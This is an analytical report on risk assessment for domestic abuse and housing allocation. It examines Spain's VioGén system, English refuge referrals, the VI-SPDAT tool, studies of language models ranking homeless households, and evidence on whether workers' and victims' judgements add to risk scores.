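A third possibility is that officers lack time or training. Eticas cites a press report that about 27,000 officers monitored VioGén cases but only 2,000 specialised in gender violence. A police union told the Times that in some places one officer was responsible for more than 100 victims. An officer who has had no time to speak to the neighbours has little reason to question the score. Raising the score also creates work, because the police must then provide the measures for the higher level.

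The 95% figure fits all three explanations, though Eticas treats it as evidence that VioGén is in practice an automated system. Its audit also cites signs that officers relied on the score more when the pandemic increased their workload. Busy officers may defer to the score more, or they may have less evidence for disagreeing with it.

The ministry could find out whether officers defer to the score or agree with it by asking them, in a random sample of cases, to record their own grade before seeing the computed one. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences decisions, recommends this order for human decisions in general. If officers often gave a higher grade first and then accepted the lower computed one, they would be deferring. If the two grades usually matched, officers would mostly be agreeing with the score, although that might be only because both they and the computer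 lacked relevant information.

The ministry could test whether lack of time matters by comparing similar cases from quiet and busy shifts, or from units with and without specialists. If officers with more time raised grades more often, workload would be part of the explanation. The ministry could also check the system's logs for how often officers change an answer after seeing the result. It would also need records of later attacks. If women whose grades officers had raised were attacked more often, despite the extra protection, than women with the same computed score whose grades were not raised, the officers had probably noticed something that the form missed.

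### How many of the women who died had low grades

The Times found VioGén grades for 98 murdered women in reports from a Spanish judicial agency. Of these women, 55 (56%) had been graded negligible or low. That is a serious failure for those women but, as with the murders and near-murders in Dorset, it doesn't show that the grades were useless, because most women in the system had low grades. In 2024, 83% of active cases were graded negligible or low.

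If the 98 women came from a caseload like that one, the 17% of women with higher grades accounted for 44% of the killings and were about four times as likely to be killed as women with lower grades, even though they received more protection. With the 2015 caseload, in which only 6% of active cases were graded medium or above, the ratio would be about 13. Neither figure is reliable, because the killings took place over many years and a woman's grade can change between her first assessment and her death.

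A count of deaths among women with low risk grades means little without the total number of women given those grades. To work out what share of the killings the score missed, researchers would also need the grades of all the women who were killed, and most of those grades are unpublished.

By the time of the investigation, 247 women had been killed after a VioGén assessment, so the grades of 149 are missing. If all 149 had been graded medium or above, only 22% of the 247 would have had negligible or low grades. If all 149 had been graded negligible or low, the share would be 83%, the same as in the 2024 caseload, and the score might have been no better than chance at identifying women who would be killed. Both extremes are unlikely but consistent with the published figures.

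The ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that a different partner committed others. These are good reasons to leave out some of the deaths or count them separately. Critics reply that the ministry has the data to do this. It knows the grade of every woman in the system and publishes caseload statistics, but it refused to give the Times the grades of the 247. It could publish the number of women assessed at each level, how long they stayed there, and how many were attacked or killed within, say, six months.

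According to the ministry, about 8% of women graded negligible and 14% of those graded low have reported further harm, compared with about 15% of women overall. Out of 100 women, 83 of them graded negligible or low, about 15 would be harmed again, and between 7 and 12 of those 15 would have had one of those two grades. If medium or above counts as a flag, the score would have missed between 44% and 77% of repeat victims. This estimate is rough because the percentages may cover different periods and protection probably prevented some attacks on women with higher grades.

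### The Eticas audit

Eticas approached the ministry in 2018 and later offered it a free, confidential audit, which the ministry did not take up. Eticas then spent seven months auditing VioGén from the outside with the Ana Bella Foundation, a network of women who have survived abuse. Eticas calls this reverse engineering, although the auditors had neither the system's data nor any way to run cases through it. They relied on interviews, the developers' publications and public court records of killings.

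In interviews with 31 women who had gone through VioGén between 2019 and 2021, more than 80% described problems with the questionnaire, such as ambiguous questions or having to answer while still in shock. One had an anxiety attack during the questions and went to hospital. About a third had never learned their risk grade. Nearly half rated the whole experience negatively and 19% rated it positively. All seven lawyers surveyed had little trust in the system.

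Eticas acknowledges that this small sample doesn't represent all victims. It recruited the women through a survivors' network, which may have attracted those with the strongest views. The interviews are still good evidence of how the answers can go wrong, which the developers' accuracy figures can't show.

The analysis of killings is weaker. The auditors identified 126 women who were killed between 2009 and 2019 after reporting abuse to the police. Of these, 71 had no protection order. Eticas assumed that VioGén had given them a low grade and called them false negatives. But the records did not include VioGén grades, and judges, who decide on protection orders, can refuse one to a woman with a high grade or grant one to a woman with a low grade. A judge in Málaga told the BBC that she sometimes does both.

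Eticas also concluded that VioGén gave lower scores to women without children. In the records, 48 of 100 murdered mothers had had a protection order, compared with 6 of 21 murdered women without children. With so small a group, the gap could plausibly be due to chance, and it may equally reflect how judges treat mothers. The auditors' claim that funding cuts directly reduce the number of extreme grades is also overstated. The developers considered resources when they set the cut-offs, but the cut-offs don't change with the budget.

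The audit's most important finding may be that 73% of the women killed in the regions and years Eticas studied had not reported their abuser to the police. VioGén therefore never assessed them, and no improvement to its score would have identified them.

Juan José López-Ossorio, who helped to create VioGén and leads the ministry's research on gender violence, dismissed the audit because Eticas had not used VioGén data. This does limit the audit's conclusions, but the ministry had declined the audit that would have used those data. He also told the BBC that an external audit could endanger the women in the system and compromise VioGén's procedures. An auditor could work with anonymised records on the ministry's own computers, which would address at least the concern about the women's safety.

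Some changes in the 2025 rules could reduce missed cases. Police must now supervise certain cases for at least three months before closing them, including any graded medium or above in the previous three months. Officers must also tell women their grade and the main reasons for it. The rule on raising grades has not changed, and officers still see the computed grade first. Valladares Rodríguez (2025) argues in *Análisis predictivo con machine learning sobre la base de datos VioGén* that the system still does not cover digital abuse, such as tracking a woman's phone, well enough, and proposes new questions about it.

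No one had independently audited VioGén when the BBC reported on Lina's death in 2025. The Ministerio del Interior's *Comprehensive follow-up system in cases of Gender Violence* describes a board that evaluates fatal cases and holds regular meetings where institutions share experience and improve their procedures. The board can find out what went wrong in a case like Hemid's, but it would also need to study women who survived to measure how often the score is right.

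## Deciding who gets a refuge or shelter place, and whether risk should decide it

In Spain, a medium-risk grade can lead police to offer a woman a move to a refuge, but it doesn't guarantee that a place is available. In England, the refuge itself decides whom to admit, and much of its decision depends on whether it can house and support her.

No published study appears to have compared refuge workers' judgement with an automated score, so nobody knows which would miss fewer women in danger. The nearest evidence comes from American homelessness services, which also have too few places and have tried for more than a decade to rank people by questionnaire.

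### Referrals and refusals at English refuges

A woman can refer herself to a refuge or be referred by a GP, social worker or helpline. The refuge then decides whether it is suitable for her and has the room and staff to support her. Women's Aid's *Unsuccessful referrals into refuge* (2024) examines why referrals to 62 English refuges failed in 2022–23.

| Recorded reason | Share of unsuccessful referrals |
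|---|---|
| Refuge could not meet her support needs | 17.5% |
| Other lack of capacity, such as no free bed | 23.1% |
| She did not accept the place | 35.4% |
| Inappropriate referral | 18.0% |
| Other or missing | 6.0% |

A refuge has to ask where the abuser lives, because some women decline a place that is too close to him. Others decline one that is too far from relatives they care for. The refuge also has to ask about each woman's health, her children, any drug or alcohol use, and whether she can pay. Women whose immigration status bars them from most benefits often can't pay. Some referrals are inappropriate because the woman is not experiencing domestic abuse or already has the refuge's support.

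A low risk grade is not among the reasons refuges record for turning women away. Danger may still affect some decisions, since a refuge that gives its last bed to the woman in most danger will probably record that it turned the other woman away for lack of capacity. But a risk score could help only when two or more women want the same bed and the refuge could support any of them. It can't help a woman who uses a wheelchair if no refuge has a suitable room, and only 1.0% of vacancies that year could take a wheelchair user.

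Refuges most often said they couldn't meet needs related to mental health and drug or alcohol use. Half the women they accepted needed mental health support, but only 17.7% of refuges had specialist mental health workers. Refuges also declined more referrals because their workers were confused about an immigration concession introduced in 2024, according to *New Report from Women's Aid Reveals Growing Barriers to Safety for Survivors*.

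The shortage has since grown worse. According to *Shortage of refuge places as demand outstrips supply* in Today's Family Lawyer, the charity's 2026 audit found that refuges had rejected 65.2% of referrals, the highest share in five years. Agencies may refer the same woman to several refuges, so this isn't the share of women who went without a place. But the figures also leave out women who were never referred because the local refuge was known to be full.

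The Independent reports that 24% of women in a study by the No Woman Turned Away project suffered further abuse while waiting for a refuge place. The project helps women who have particular difficulty finding a place, so the figure may be lower for other women.

### The VI-SPDAT questionnaire

American homelessness services must give priority to the people in greatest need. Many have used the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool) to do this. The consultancy OrgCode and the charity Community Solutions released it in 2013, and by 2015 services in at least 39 states were using it, according to *Looking Back at the VI-SPDAT Before Moving Forward* (Moses and Oliva, 2022).

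An interviewer, who may have had little training, asks about the person's housing history, health, daily life and exposure to harm. The answers are added up into a score, and a one-point difference can change the type of help the person gets. High scorers qualify for permanent subsidised housing with support, middle scorers for a short-term subsidy, and low scorers for help finding ordinary affordable housing.

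Researchers have no record of who was truly vulnerable, so they have tested whether the VI-SPDAT gives consistent scores and whether those scores predict who will become homeless again. *Reliability and Validity of the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT)* (Brown, Cummings and colleagues, 2018) used records on 1,495 people who took the first version between 2014 and 2016. Among those who took it twice, 89% got a different score the second time, according to Homeless Hub's *New Research on the Reliability and Validity of the VI-SPDAT* (2018).

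That figure may understate the tool's reliability. It includes people whose score changed by only one point, and some people's circumstances will have changed between interviews. A service would learn more from the share of people whose second score qualified them for a different type of housing.

NLIHC's *Research Identifies Limitations to Reliability of Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tools (SPDATs)* (2025) describes a later study of Utah's records, which found that scores from repeat interviews agreed more closely when the same worker did both than when different workers did. This may be because people speak more openly to a worker they already know. Answers to the short form's questions were also poorly correlated with one another, while a longer version, whose interviewers need more training, did better. Scores became less consistent as the gap between interviews grew, particularly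 when it was six months to a year.

If a refuge used a formula to score risk from a short intake call, the score would reflect only what the woman is willing to say. She may hold back because she is speaking to a stranger, perhaps with the abuser nearby.

Evidence is mixed on whether the score predicts a return to homelessness. Brown and colleagues found that the total score did not significantly predict who would return to homeless services, and that the kind of housing people had received was a better predictor. High scorers qualified for the most support, which may have hidden some of the score's predictive power, just as protection can make a correct police grade look wrong by preventing harm. Moses and Oliva cite another study in which the youth version did predict who would become homeless again.

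Moses and Oliva also count at least three studies that found racial disparities in the scores. Average scores may differ because one group has greater needs, so a disparity alone doesn't prove that a questionnaire is unfair. Rehn (2026), in *Chronically Inaccurate?*, therefore compared people who appeared equally vulnerable overall and tested whether those from one group were less likely to earn points on a particular question.

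Rehn analysed 57,767 Utah records covering the VI-SPDAT and its longer versions. People of colour scored lower than White people, men lower than women, older adults lower than younger adults, and veterans lower than non-veterans. People of colour also had one of the highest rates of return to shelters when they did not get housing, which suggests that their lower scores did not reflect lower need. But return to a shelter is an imperfect measure of need, because it leaves out people who sleep in a car or go back to an abuser.

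Domestic violence organisations have a related complaint. *Determining Housing Needs for DV/SV Survivors* (2020), from New York State's domestic violence coalition (NYSCADV), says the VI-SPDAT has "serious limitations" and recommends a short conversation guided by a decision tree instead. No published study appears to have measured how often the tool underrates survivors. But a woman who left home last night after years of abuse may have no history of sleeping rough, jail or frequent emergency care, so she could earn few points even if she is in more danger than anyone else on the list.

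OrgCode announced in December 2020 that it would phase the tool out. It gave as reasons that some communities had let the score alone decide who got housing, some interviewers lacked proper training, and arguments about the tool were distracting from efforts to end homelessness. It did not accept that the questionnaire itself had failed, and complained that evaluators had not consulted the questionnaire's creators about its purpose.

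Dropping a score doesn't by itself make decisions fairer. Moses and Oliva point out that when caseworkers have complete discretion, a person's chance of housing can depend on which caseworker she gets. They want whatever replaces a score to keep a standard process and a clear definition of vulnerability.

Allegheny County replaced the questionnaire in 2020 with the Allegheny Housing Assessment, which computes a score from the county's linked records. The score estimates the chance that someone who remains unhoused will, within a year, have a psychiatric hospital stay, be booked into jail or make at least four emergency department visits. Because the assessment uses records, people don't have to describe painful events to a stranger, and the score doesn't vary with the interviewer.

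But an assault by a partner is not one of the three outcomes. A woman whose abuser kept her away from doctors may also have few records, so her isolation could lower her score. A refuge that used such a score would be ranking women by their expected use of public services, which is a poor substitute for their danger from an abuser.

### Caseworkers, simple rules and language models

Between 2007 and 2014, before they had a score, caseworkers in St Louis, Missouri, used no explicit formula to decide who got a bed in an emergency shelter and who got transitional housing, a longer stay with more support. In *Discretionary Trees*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2023) took 12,546 allocations from the records, some of them for two other kinds of help, and tried to reproduce them using decision trees with no more than four questions in a row.

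These simple rules matched 9,481 of the allocations, about three-quarters. Under one rule, households headed by a man with an income below about $667 a month got transitional housing if the household had called the hotline before or the man was under 23. The researchers treated the rest of the allocations as examples of caseworkers' discretion.

They then asked whether this discretion had helped. For each household, they estimated:

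benefit = chance of returning to homelessness after a shelter stay − chance of returning after transitional housing

Caseworkers had given transitional housing to 688 households that the rules would have sent to a shelter. These households had a higher average estimated benefit than random groups of the same size drawn from all those the rules would have sent to a shelter. Another 749 households went to a shelter when the rules predicted transitional housing, and they appeared to lose no more than a typical group. Caseworkers had no access to these estimates, so this is some evidence that they could recognise who would gain from extra support.

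This is weaker evidence that the caseworkers noticed things a score could not capture. A more complex model, using only recorded facts about the households, predicted both shelter and transitional housing allocations with an AUC of about 0.94. Much of the apparent discretion may therefore have been a more complicated rule applied to facts already on file. The benefits were also estimated by a model, and nobody observed what would have happened to the same households with the other kind of help. Both groups were less vulnerable than average, so the study provides little evidence about how well caseworkers identify the people in most danger.

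The same research group later tested whether language models could do the ranking. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) used the VI-SPDAT answers of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people in St Louis. A model read the answers of two households at a time and chose which should get transitional housing. The researchers did this for about 40% of possible pairs and combined the choices into a ranking.

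Two models each ranked the households in every group twice. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, agreement between a model's two runs ranged from 0.03 to 0.48. A household near the top of the list on one run could easily be near the bottom on the next. Some of this instability may come from comparing different pairs in each run, but a service is unlikely to accept that as a reason for a family to lose its place.

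The models' rankings had almost no relationship to the VI-SPDAT scores, with agreement between −0.20 and 0.22. Those scores have weaknesses, so the low agreement doesn't show that the models were wrong. The models were also told to choose which household to prioritise for transitional housing, but not told to put the most vulnerable first. A model could have chosen the household likely to benefit most, which may not be the most vulnerable.

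The models also did not predict caseworkers' decisions well. For single adults, the VI-SPDAT's AUC for predicting who received intensive help was 0.69, compared with about 0.62 for one model and 0.52 for the other. For families and young people, every method was close to chance. Available housing affects who gets help, so even a good measure of need might not predict these decisions closely.

In a follow-up, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, separated two ways in which a ranking can be unreliable. A model may contradict itself within a run by preferring Anna to Beth, Beth to Carol and Carol to Anna. No ranking can respect all three choices. The researchers counted these circles and computed a coefficient of consistency:

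consistency = 1 − (number of circles ÷ largest possible number)

Among 30 households there are 4,060 possible groups of three, of which at most 1,120 can form circles. Tossing a coin for every pair would produce about 1,015 circles and a consistency of about 0.09. A model with no circles would score 1 but might still rank the households differently on another run, so the researchers also compared rankings from separate runs.

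Three models were tested on the St Louis data and on data from emergency department patients. Llama contradicted itself least in all four datasets. Qwen usually contradicted itself most, but its rankings were the most stable from run to run. A service that ran only one of these tests would therefore choose Llama or Qwen depending on which test it ran. Neither test can detect a model that consistently puts the wrong person first.

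The models that ranked households in these two studies were all small and are now old. The researchers ran them on their own computers to keep people's answers confidential, and a refuge would have even stronger reasons to do the same. Newer models may rank more consistently, but a service would still need evidence that they rank people in the right order.

### High-risk referrals in Utah

A woman can receive no help even when her risk is assessed correctly. Since 2023 Utah has required police to ask victims of partner violence 11 questions about their risk of being killed, including about guns, threats and choking. If the answers indicate high risk, the officer is meant to call a domestic violence organisation from the scene so that an advocate can talk to the victim and arrange shelter.

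Knox reports in *Victims ‘slipping through the cracks’ of Utah’s domestic violence law* that these organisations received 6,458 high-risk referrals in the year to June 2026, but only about 28% included a call from the scene. Police therefore graded roughly 4,650 victims high-risk without connecting them to an advocate at the scene.

For the others, the organisation gets an email from a state website where officers submit the assessment. Officers don't have to include the victim's phone number, and at a crisis centre in Ogden it is missing from the great majority of entries. Even when the centre has a number, privacy laws restrict how it can follow up. Its advocates worry that a victim who is told she is in danger, and then hears nothing more, won't ask for help again.

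The law requires only a referral, though its sponsor remembered it as requiring a phone call. Some officers have no work phone, some patrol areas with poor coverage, and some apparently regard the assessment as paperwork. Closer cooperation is possible, as in Ogden, where police work with the local centre daily and receive training from it.

Utah would put far more victims in touch with advocates by having officers call advocates more often than by improving the screening questions. Suppose 100 victims are in serious danger, the questions identify 80 of them, and officers call an advocate for 28% of those 80. About 22 of the 100 would then speak to an advocate from the scene. If better questions identified 90, the number would rise to about 25. If officers kept the same questions but called in two-thirds of high-risk cases, as the law's sponsor hopes, it would rise to about 53.

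Intimate partner homicides in Utah fell from 14 in 2024 to 10 in 2025, but numbers this small can change by chance. Six of the ten deaths in 2025 followed an earlier assessment involving the same perpetrator. Knox doesn't report how police had graded those cases or whether they had called an advocate, so it isn't clear whether the questions or the response failed.

### The case against sorting people by predicted risk

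Some clinicians and researchers would stop using predicted risk to decide who gets help. They developed the argument mainly for suicide and self-harm, and it has four steps:

1. Serious harm is rare among the people a service sees.
2. When harm is rare, no available method can pick out a high-risk group in which most people will come to harm.
3. A low grade keeps help from people who need it, including many who will later come to harm.
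4. Services should therefore offer help according to each person's needs.

Suicide and domestic homicide are clearly so rare that most flags for them will be false alarms. That argument is weaker for repeat violence, which followed about 6% to 12% of cases in the British police studies.

Spittal and colleagues (2025) pooled 53 studies of machine learning models for predicting suicide or hospital-treated self-harm, and found the models no better than the older scales. About 6% of the people the models classified as high-risk later died by suicide, and fewer than 20% returned to hospital for self-harm. More than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide had been classified as low-risk.

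Official guidance in England has adopted the argument. In 2022 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which sets clinical standards for the health service, told staff not to use risk scales, or grades of low, medium and high, to predict suicide or repeated self-harm. It also told them not to use these tools to decide who gets treatment or who can go home, and to assess each person's needs and how to keep them safe instead. NHS England's 2025 guidance on staying safe from suicide takes the same position for mental health services.

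This guidance rejects using forecasts to decide which patients get help. Staff must still respond to immediate danger, such as when a patient has just taken an overdose or describes a plan for tonight. The distinction resembles the one between prognostic and diagnostic tasks. A crisis line can therefore ask whether an attempt is under way without contradicting the guidance.

Depending on a service's rules, a low risk grade can lead it to withhold help. In domestic abuse work, victims with lower DASH grades rarely reach a multi-agency conference. Today's Family Lawyer's *Dash assessment “doesn’t work” says Safeguarding Minster* reports Jess Phillips's view that years of cuts had in effect made DASH part of a "rationed" service. In Spain, Lobna Hemid's low score reportedly counted against her even after new threats. A service could avoid this harm by using grades to add help but never to refuse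 it.

Refuge (2025), a British charity that runs domestic abuse services, says there is "no such thing as a 'low-risk' domestic abuse case" and that every survivor should have support whatever her risk grade. But it routinely uses the DASH risk checklist for safety planning and would support a better tool. These positions are consistent, because a worker can use a question about strangulation to plan for a woman's safety without using the answer to decide whether she deserves help.

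The final step, offering help by need, is the hardest to apply to refuges because it works only if there is enough help, and England has 22.2% fewer refuge bedspaces than the Council of Europe recommends. Refuges already consider women's needs, but often as a reason to refuse a place, because a woman who needs mental health care or a wheelchair-accessible room is harder to accommodate. Without more specialist places, allocating by need could leave the same women waiting.

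### When a weak prediction is still useful

A refuge with one free bed and two suitable women has to choose between them, even if it refuses to grade their risk. Choosing the first to call favours women who can get to a phone, and choosing the one who is easiest to support favours women with fewer problems. If the refuge wants to put danger first, it only needs to judge which of the two is in more danger, and a risk assessment with a low positive predictive value may still be able to do that.

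Suppose one of the two women will be seriously attacked if she doesn't get the bed. A coin toss would pick her 50% of the time. The AUCs from the British police studies imply that officers' grades would pick her about 54% of the time and the best model about 75%, with ties settled by a coin toss. The advantage over a coin toss would probably be smaller at a refuge, because the women who seek places there are likely to differ less in their level of danger than victims who call the police.

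Even a perfect forecast of each woman's danger at home wouldn't settle who should get a refuge place, because a place reduces risk more for some women than for others. Suppose one woman has a 30% chance of a serious attack at home and a 20% chance in this refuge, because her abuser works nearby and may find her. Another has a 20% chance at home and a 4% chance in the refuge. The first is in more danger, but a place would reduce her risk by 10 percentage points and the second woman's by 16. The refuge would prevent more attacks by admitting the second woman, and it should look for a safer place elsewhere for the first.

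People disagree about which households should come first. Pokharel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 458 members of the public chose which of two homeless households should get transitional housing. Some favoured the household more likely to become homeless again, and others favoured the one with better prospects. Seeing a computed prediction made undecided people more likely to choose the household with better prospects.

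Seven of eight language models favoured the household with better prospects when given only the predictions. American homelessness policy requires services to put the most vulnerable first, so a model that isn't told whom to prioritise may favour households that the service would not. A refuge would have to decide on its aim before it could judge whether any ranking was accurate.

The cost of the response matters as well. A service that compares costs and benefits should act on a flag when:

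chance of harm × benefit of acting if the person is in danger > cost of acting

Suppose only 5% of high-risk flags are correct. If each flag leads to a ten-minute call with an advocate, the service spends 200 minutes for each person in serious danger it reaches, and few people would object to that. Offering a three-month refuge stay for each flag would take 20 stays, or five years' use of one bed, to reach one such person. The other 19 women are also fleeing abuse, so their stays would not be wasted, but the 20 stays would leave no room for anyone the score had missed.

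This defence of weak scores has a limit. If a service can offer calls to 20 people for the sake of one of them, it may be able to offer calls to everyone, and then no one misses out because of a low grade. Utah could offer every victim a call with an advocate and use the 11 questions to decide whose call is urgent. Predicted risk is most useful for help that a service can't give to everyone but can give to many people who turn out not to need it.

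Refuges rarely have enough places for every woman who calls. They could still offer each caller a safety plan and help with finding somewhere to stay, whatever her risk grade. They could then match women to vacancies by needs and location, and consider danger when two women could use the same bed. Workers would never close a referral because of a low score alone, and they would need to ask about risk again if a woman's circumstances changed while she waited.

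## What a worker can see that a score cannot, and the reverse

Letting workers override a low score makes sense only if they can recognise some of the danger that the score misses. Roehl, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2005), in *Intimate Partner Violence Risk Assessment Validation Study*, describe a police officer who answered a domestic violence call that looked like the other minor ones he had handled. While he was interviewing the victim, the hair on the back of his neck stood up, and he didn't know why. He may have noticed a real sign of danger, but he told the story afterwards, to a review of a death in the case, and nobody knows how often he had felt the same alarm at calls that led to nothing.

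### What it means to add information

A worker adds information to a score if, among people with the same score, the worker's judgement helps distinguish those who come to harm from those who don't. Suppose 100 callers have the same low score and 10 of them later come to harm. A counsellor rates 20 of the 100 as high-risk. If 6 of those 20 come to harm (30%), compared with 4 of the other 80 (5%), her ratings add information. If 2 of the 20 and 8 of the other 80 come to harm, the rate is 10% in both groups and her ratings add none.

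Workers nearly always know facts that the score leaves out. People often cite this to defend workers' judgement, but it is one of the weaker arguments, because an extra fact helps only if it is related to the harm and the worker draws the right conclusion from it.

Workers sometimes catch people whom the score missed, but this can happen by chance. Even when the counsellor's ratings added nothing, she caught two such people, as many as she could have expected to catch by picking 20 names at random. A service that collects stories of such catches will find some however poor its workers' judgement is.

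The disputed SafeUT conversations come close to meeting the stricter definition. Reviewers agreed that about half of the conversations that only the counsellor had rated higher-risk were higher-risk. The proportion is very unlikely to be that high among conversations that both the counsellor and the model had rated lower, so the counsellors probably did add information to the model's flags.

Two callers can have the same score for different reasons, one because of a past suicide attempt and the other because of heavy drinking. A counsellor who can tell which of them is in more danger may be making better use of the recorded facts, and a better formula could do the same. But if she can tell which of two callers is in more danger when their recorded facts are identical, no formula based on those facts can match her.

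### Swapping the workers' predictions

In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) built a statistical test of whether workers' predictions add anything to the recorded facts. Researchers start by assuming that they don't, so that among people with the same recorded facts, outcomes are independent of the workers' predictions. They then look for evidence against that assumption by pairing people with the same recorded facts and swapping the predictions within each pair.

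Suppose two callers give a crisis line the same answers. The counsellor rates one high-risk and the other low-risk, and only the caller rated high-risk later attempts suicide. Both ratings were right, so swapping them would produce one missed case and one false alarm. If the counsellor had rated the callers the other way round, swapping the ratings would correct two errors. If both callers had the same rating or the same outcome, swapping would not change the number of errors.

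Now suppose researchers find 200 such pairs.

| Ratings and outcomes in the pair | Pairs | Effect of swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Only one caller came to harm, and only she had a high rating | 12 | Two more errors |
| Only one caller came to harm, and only the other had a high rating | 4 | Two fewer errors |
| Same rating or same outcome | 184 | None |

If the ratings contained no information beyond the answers, either caller in each of the 16 informative pairs would be equally likely to have the high rating. A split of 12 to 4 or better in the counsellors' favour would then happen about 4% of the time, so a 12 to 4 split is fairly good evidence that the counsellors add information. A split of 10 to 6 or better would happen about 23% of the time, so 10 to 6 would be weak evidence.

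Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with bleeding in the gut. Doctors can assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a checklist that gives points for nine facts such as blood pressure and pulse. The researchers treated a decision to admit a patient as a prediction of serious trouble, defined as urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of going home.

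They formed 1,808 pairs, of which 70 were informative. Swapping the decisions would have added errors in 66 of these and removed them in 4. Some pairs were not exact matches, but the split was similar, 42 to 2, among the 1,000 closest pairs, which were identical on the nine facts. When the researchers paired patients by total score instead, the split was 71 to 5. The doctors evidently knew something beyond the nine facts.

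Yet the doctors' decisions were less accurate overall than a simple rule. They admitted 86% of patients, including 99% of those with serious trouble, and were right 55% of the time. A rule of admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have admitted 80% of patients, including 98% of those with serious trouble, and been right 60% of the time. A worker can notice a useful fact and still weigh the rest of the case badly. In one of the researchers' simulations, the expert's average squared error was twice the formula's, but the test still detected the expert's extra knowledge in 94% of trials.

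So a positive result shows that workers have something to add to a score, but not that they should overrule it. A service still has to find a way to use what they add without also taking on their mistakes.

The test can also mislead when the worker's decision affects the outcome, as Alur and colleagues acknowledge. A patient can have urgent treatment in hospital only if someone admits her. Suppose a doctor admits one of two identical patients, who is then treated, and sends the other home, where she recovers. The doctor looks right about both in the records, even if the second patient would have had the same treatment had she stayed. The researchers argue that this problem is limited because a different specialist usually decides on treatment and because their data included returns to the same hospital group.

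On a crisis line, the more common error would be to mistake correct high ratings for false alarms, because successful protection prevents the predicted harm. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts a test for expertise to college advising, where advisers' actions can also change outcomes. It checks whether those actions predict students' later results in ways that administrative data can't explain. A positive result is necessary to show that advisers target their help expertly, but it isn't enough to prove it.

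Small services would struggle to use the test. In simulations with 200 cases, it detected expertise reliably only when the experts could pick the right person from an otherwise identical pair about 75% of the time. With 1,200 cases, about 60% was enough. A refuge that runs the test on 200 referrals and detects no expertise therefore can't conclude that its workers add nothing.

### Clinicians, records and patients' own answers

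Another approach, which Alur and colleagues also mention, is to build one model with the workers' predictions and one without, then compare them on new cases. *Prediction of Suicide Attempts Using Clinician Assessment* (Nock, Millner and colleagues, 2022) used this approach for 1,818 patients with psychiatric problems at the emergency department of Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. This study is probably the closest evidence to a crisis line's situation.

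Each patient's clinician estimated the chance of a suicide attempt within one month and within six months. Patients spent about 25 minutes on a tablet answering questions about their history, symptoms and suicidal thoughts, and doing two short reaction-time tests. A computer calculated a third prediction from their earlier medical records. About 13% of patients attempted suicide within a month and 22% within six months. The table gives the AUC for each source and combination.

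| Source of the prediction | Within 1 month | Within 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Records | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Records and clinician | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Patient's answers | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Patient's answers and clinician | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Patient's answers and records | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| All three | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Clinicians' assessments improved the predictions from records, particularly for the first month, but added almost nothing once the model had the patients' own answers. This suggests that much of what clinicians knew beyond the records came from what patients had told them, which patients could also report on a tablet. Patients may even have disclosed more on the tablet, since Nock and colleagues cite research showing that people disclose sensitive matters more readily to a computer than to a clinician.

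The differences are uncertain because the standard errors are between 0.03 and 0.05, and the test group probably included only about 40 people who attempted suicide within a month. Many patients also dropped out. The one-month survey was completed by 1,102 patients and the six-month survey by 1,220, but the researchers also checked medical records for attempts and adjusted for the dropouts.

The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the clinicians. They had to estimate the risk if the patient went untreated, but many patients received treatment, which may have prevented some of the attempts that clinicians predicted. Nock and colleagues think this effect was small, because the evidence that admission prevents suicide is weak.

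What a worker adds depends on what the score already includes. A screener who talks to callers can add something to a score based on old records, but a counsellor may add much less to one based on the caller's own answers to good questions. The list of questions need not be long, since a model with the records and 20 items from the patients' survey predicted attempts in the first month as well as one with the whole survey. The 29% of patients it ranked highest accounted for 65% of the attempts in that month.

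Services can also put some of what workers notice into the score. *Clinical Note–Extracted Psychosocial Factors for Predicting Suicide Attempt Among ED Patients* reports on 4,661 patients who went home after coming to an emergency department with suicidal thoughts. Adding facts about the patients' lives from clinicians' notes to a model based on clinical data significantly improved its predictions, and chronic stress was the strongest predictor. The model still depended on the clinicians' work, because it could use only what they had asked about and written down.

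### Victims' own estimates of danger

Victims of domestic abuse know things about the abuser that no worker or record can supply. Roehl and colleagues describe Galina Komar, who told a judge that her former boyfriend would kill her. The judge released the man, who later shot her and himself at her workplace. The judge said the case had been indistinguishable from hundreds of other minor assault cases that didn't end in murder. Her warning might have distinguished it, although the judge may have heard similar warnings from many women who survived.

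Victims' estimates improve predictions of further violence when added to established risk factors. The University of Michigan's *Battered women are good predictors of future abuse* summarises a study in which Weisz, Tolman and Saunders interviewed 177 victims of severe abuse and contacted them again four months later. Nearly all the women who had predicted no further violence were right, as were most of those who had strongly predicted more. Their predictions and the risk factors together were significantly more accurate than the risk factors alone. *Predicting Levels of Abuse and Reassault Among Batterer Program Participants* also recommends that services ask women how they assess their risk and heed their answers.

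This doesn't necessarily conflict with the British police studies, where victims' fear did little to predict another recorded attack. Being very frightened is different from expecting an attack in the next few months. The British researchers also relied on police records, which leave out attacks that women don't report, while Weisz and colleagues asked the women themselves.

Women are much less good at recognising that a partner may kill them. Campbell, Webster and colleagues report in *Assessing Risk Factors for Intimate Partner Homicide* that almost half of the murdered women they studied had not recognised how much danger they were in. Roehl and colleagues give a similar figure for a group that also included women who had survived an attempted murder. As possible explanations, they mention that playing down the danger may help a woman cope with a relationship she is still in, or survive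 when leaving could provoke a lethal attack. The figures are approximate because researchers must rely on other people's memories of what a murdered woman believed.

Experience may also explain the difference. A woman whose partner has attacked her many times has seen what leads up to an attack and can use this to predict another one, but she has no similar experience to help her predict whether he will kill her.

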